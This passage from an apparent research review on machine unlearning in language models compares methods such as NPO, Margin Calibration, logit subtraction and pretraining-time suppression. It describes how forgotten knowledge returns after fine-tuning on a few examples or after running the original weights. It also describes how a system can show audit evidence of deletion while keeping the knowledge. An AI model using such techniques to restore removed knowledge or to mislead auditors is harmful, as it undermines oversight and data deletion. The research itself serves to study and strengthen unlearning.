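The gradient of a suppression loss such as NPO shrinks as the forgotten text becomes unlikely. The retain term keeps raising that text's probability, because retained and forgotten answers share much of their wording. Training settles where the two effects balance, which can leave the margin above the retrained model's. More epochs with the same loss would then make little difference.

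This account is less complete for methods such as gradient difference and UNDIAL, whose push to forget does not fade in the same way. For these, the proof assumes that the retain term keeps the forgotten answers above a certain level. The margins still show that these methods stopped above the retrained model, but the theory does not explain why.

A model can also have a high margin and over-forget elsewhere in the answer, because the margin is measured at only one position. For example, PDU, a method that limits the loss on retained data, left a 1-billion-parameter model with almost no sign of the forgotten answers and a utility of 0. After training on 20 examples, the model nevertheless had a ROUGE score of 0.43 on the other forgotten questions.

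Averaged over all 14 methods, that score was 0.41. Yin and colleagues treat this as substantial recovery, but some of it may be the return of TOFU's answer style rather than its facts, because fluent answers in the right style also raise ROUGE scores. The retrained Llama 2 in Ji and colleagues' experiments scored 0.40 on the same task without any relearning, although the comparison is rough because the models differ. Giving a retrained model the same 20 examples would help separate the two effects.

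Yin and colleagues' remedy, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training with a push that depends on the margin instead of the token's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa(m_t-m_t^{\text{retrained}})}\right)\right]$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the push changes near the target. As long as the model's margin is above the retrained model's, the push stays strong even if the token is already unlikely. A KL term on unrelated instructions limits other changes. The table shows ROUGE scores on the remaining forgotten questions after relearning from 20 examples.

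| Method | Without Margin Calibration | With Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 14 methods | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The treatment that lowered these scores also reduced average model utility from 0.27 to 0.11. Only two of the 14 treated models passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05, up from none before the treatment. MMLU accuracy held up better at the two larger model sizes, staying within 0.03 of the untreated model for 11 of the 14 methods.

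Margin Calibration also lowered the margin far below the retrained model's. On the smallest model, the average difference was 30.8, which corresponds to making the correct token about 24 trillion times less likely relative to its strongest competitor. A score of 0.03 after relearning is therefore evidence of extreme suppression.

Seven variants of NPO designed to resist relearning did no better than NPO itself, averaging 0.41 against its 0.35. Margin Calibration lowered the variants' average to 0.21. A version of Margin Calibration that did not need a retrained model was almost as resistant, but reduced average utility further, to 0.07.

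### What logit subtraction leaves in place

Logit subtraction leaves the original model unchanged, so it offers protection only while the provider combines that model's output with the output of the assistant models. Anyone who has the original weights can run the model alone and get the knowledge back, without fine-tuning or special prompts. Subtraction by itself therefore offers no protection for weights that a developer plans to publish.

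It also leaves no change in the weights for an auditor to inspect. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, raise this problem in a study of how a provider could show that it carried out a deletion request. The auditor they have in mind is the provider itself, which has access to the models before and after unlearning. For each answer of $|y|$ tokens, the provider computes

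$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\right]$$

If the probability of "physicist" falls from 0.94 to 0.42, that token contributes about 0.8. An unchanged answer about Aristotle scores 0. The audit score measures how well this gap separates the forget set from the retain set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

On TOFU's 10% task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO and UNDIAL scored 1.0, while plain gradient ascent scored 0.62. None of the 11 methods Tiwary and colleagues tested did well on all four of their criteria: the audit, forgetting, retained knowledge and resistance to an outsider who tries to identify the forgotten data.

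A provider could calculate the audit's gap from the output of logit subtraction, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The gap would show that the system had become less likely to produce the deleted text while the assistant models were running, but not that the original model had lost it. For new weights, a large gap likewise shows only that their output changed, and the knowledge may return after rounding or fine-tuning.

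Tiwary and colleagues' own solution shows that a system can produce evidence of unlearning without removing the knowledge. They first train the unlearned model to have a large audit gap. When the system runs, the original model writes every draft, and the unlearned model helps detect drafts that reveal forgotten text. The system rejects those drafts and tries again, which hides the audit gap from users but keeps the original model in use. The researchers warn that applying their method to published weights would create serious privacy risks.

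### When controlling the output is enough

Many providers keep their model's weights private and only let users send it prompts. Merchant and Levy argue that these providers often don't need to change the weights, and that doing so can do more harm than good. A provider can instead add or update an assistant as deletion requests arrive, without risking damage to the original model each time. The argument is strongest for blocking copied text or harmful answers, where the provider mainly needs to control what users receive. It is weaker if the law requires the provider to remove personal data from the model itself.

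A method that controls the output still has to keep forgotten facts hidden when a user samples many answers. If each answer had a 2% chance of revealing a forgotten fact, a user who sampled 100 independent answers would have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. Merchant and Levy therefore tested Divergence Decoding on TOFU with repeated sampling. Even over many attempts, the version distilled into one model revealed forgotten information about as rarely as the retrained model. The versions that kept the assistants running also did well.

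This is good evidence that the distilled model did more than change its single most likely answer. Merchant and Levy also found that the gradients of the distillation loss were spread throughout the network and were largest in the middle layers, where earlier work had located factual associations. They take this as a sign that distillation changes more than the final layers. But they measured these gradients before updating any weights, so the result shows where training would change the network but not which knowledge it removed.

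The distilled model was not tested after 4-bit rounding or further fine-tuning. Its success under repeated sampling is most relevant to a provider that controls access, and gives less assurance to one that plans to publish the weights.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

If unlearning after training is so easy to reverse, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this on medical knowledge by training models from scratch. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

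They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and measured how much text it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained without filtering. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens. Token filtering removes individual medical words instead of whole documents. They applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Model size | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | Suppression during pretraining |
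|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression during pretraining, the largest model needed about 20 times as much text to relearn the knowledge as it did with filtering alone. Suppression raised the loss on general text by only 0.01 compared with no filtering, but it did more harm to knowledge of biology, the closest subject.

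Glarou and Jaggi also asked whether the model should learn a particular replacement for the medical text. They compared plain gradient ascent with six other losses on the smallest model. Two of the six limit the suppression without specifying a full replacement distribution. The other four train the model towards one of the following:

- equal probabilities for all tokens;
- Unilogit's target, which fixes only the observed token's probability;
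- the predictions of an earlier checkpoint of the same model;
- the predictions of a smaller model trained on the filtered text.

Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and loss on general text. Its advantage also seemed to persist on the 224-million-parameter model, where the researchers tested only the best losses. Each setting had one fine-tuning run, so small differences may be due to chance.

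The result is surprising because the smaller model resembles the clean assistant that works well in logit subtraction. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining already teaches the model useful predictions, so the suppression loss doesn't have to. Gradient ascent here also takes place among thousands of ordinary training steps, which repair some of its side effects. Those steps are missing when a developer applies gradient ascent alone to a finished model.

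Strong suppression did not always survive fine-tuning. Optimizers keep running statistics of past gradients, and the main experiments kept separate statistics for ordinary training and suppression. When both used the same statistics, the smallest model looked much worse at medicine, but nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. Sharing the statistics made the model no harder to retrain and did far more damage to its performance on biology.

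All the models eventually relearned the medical material. Even the largest needed only 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of the amount used in its pretraining. Medicine also stood in for more dangerous subjects, and the largest model was small by current standards. A developer must choose what to suppress before pretraining begins, so they cannot use the method to meet a deletion request that arrives after the model is finished.
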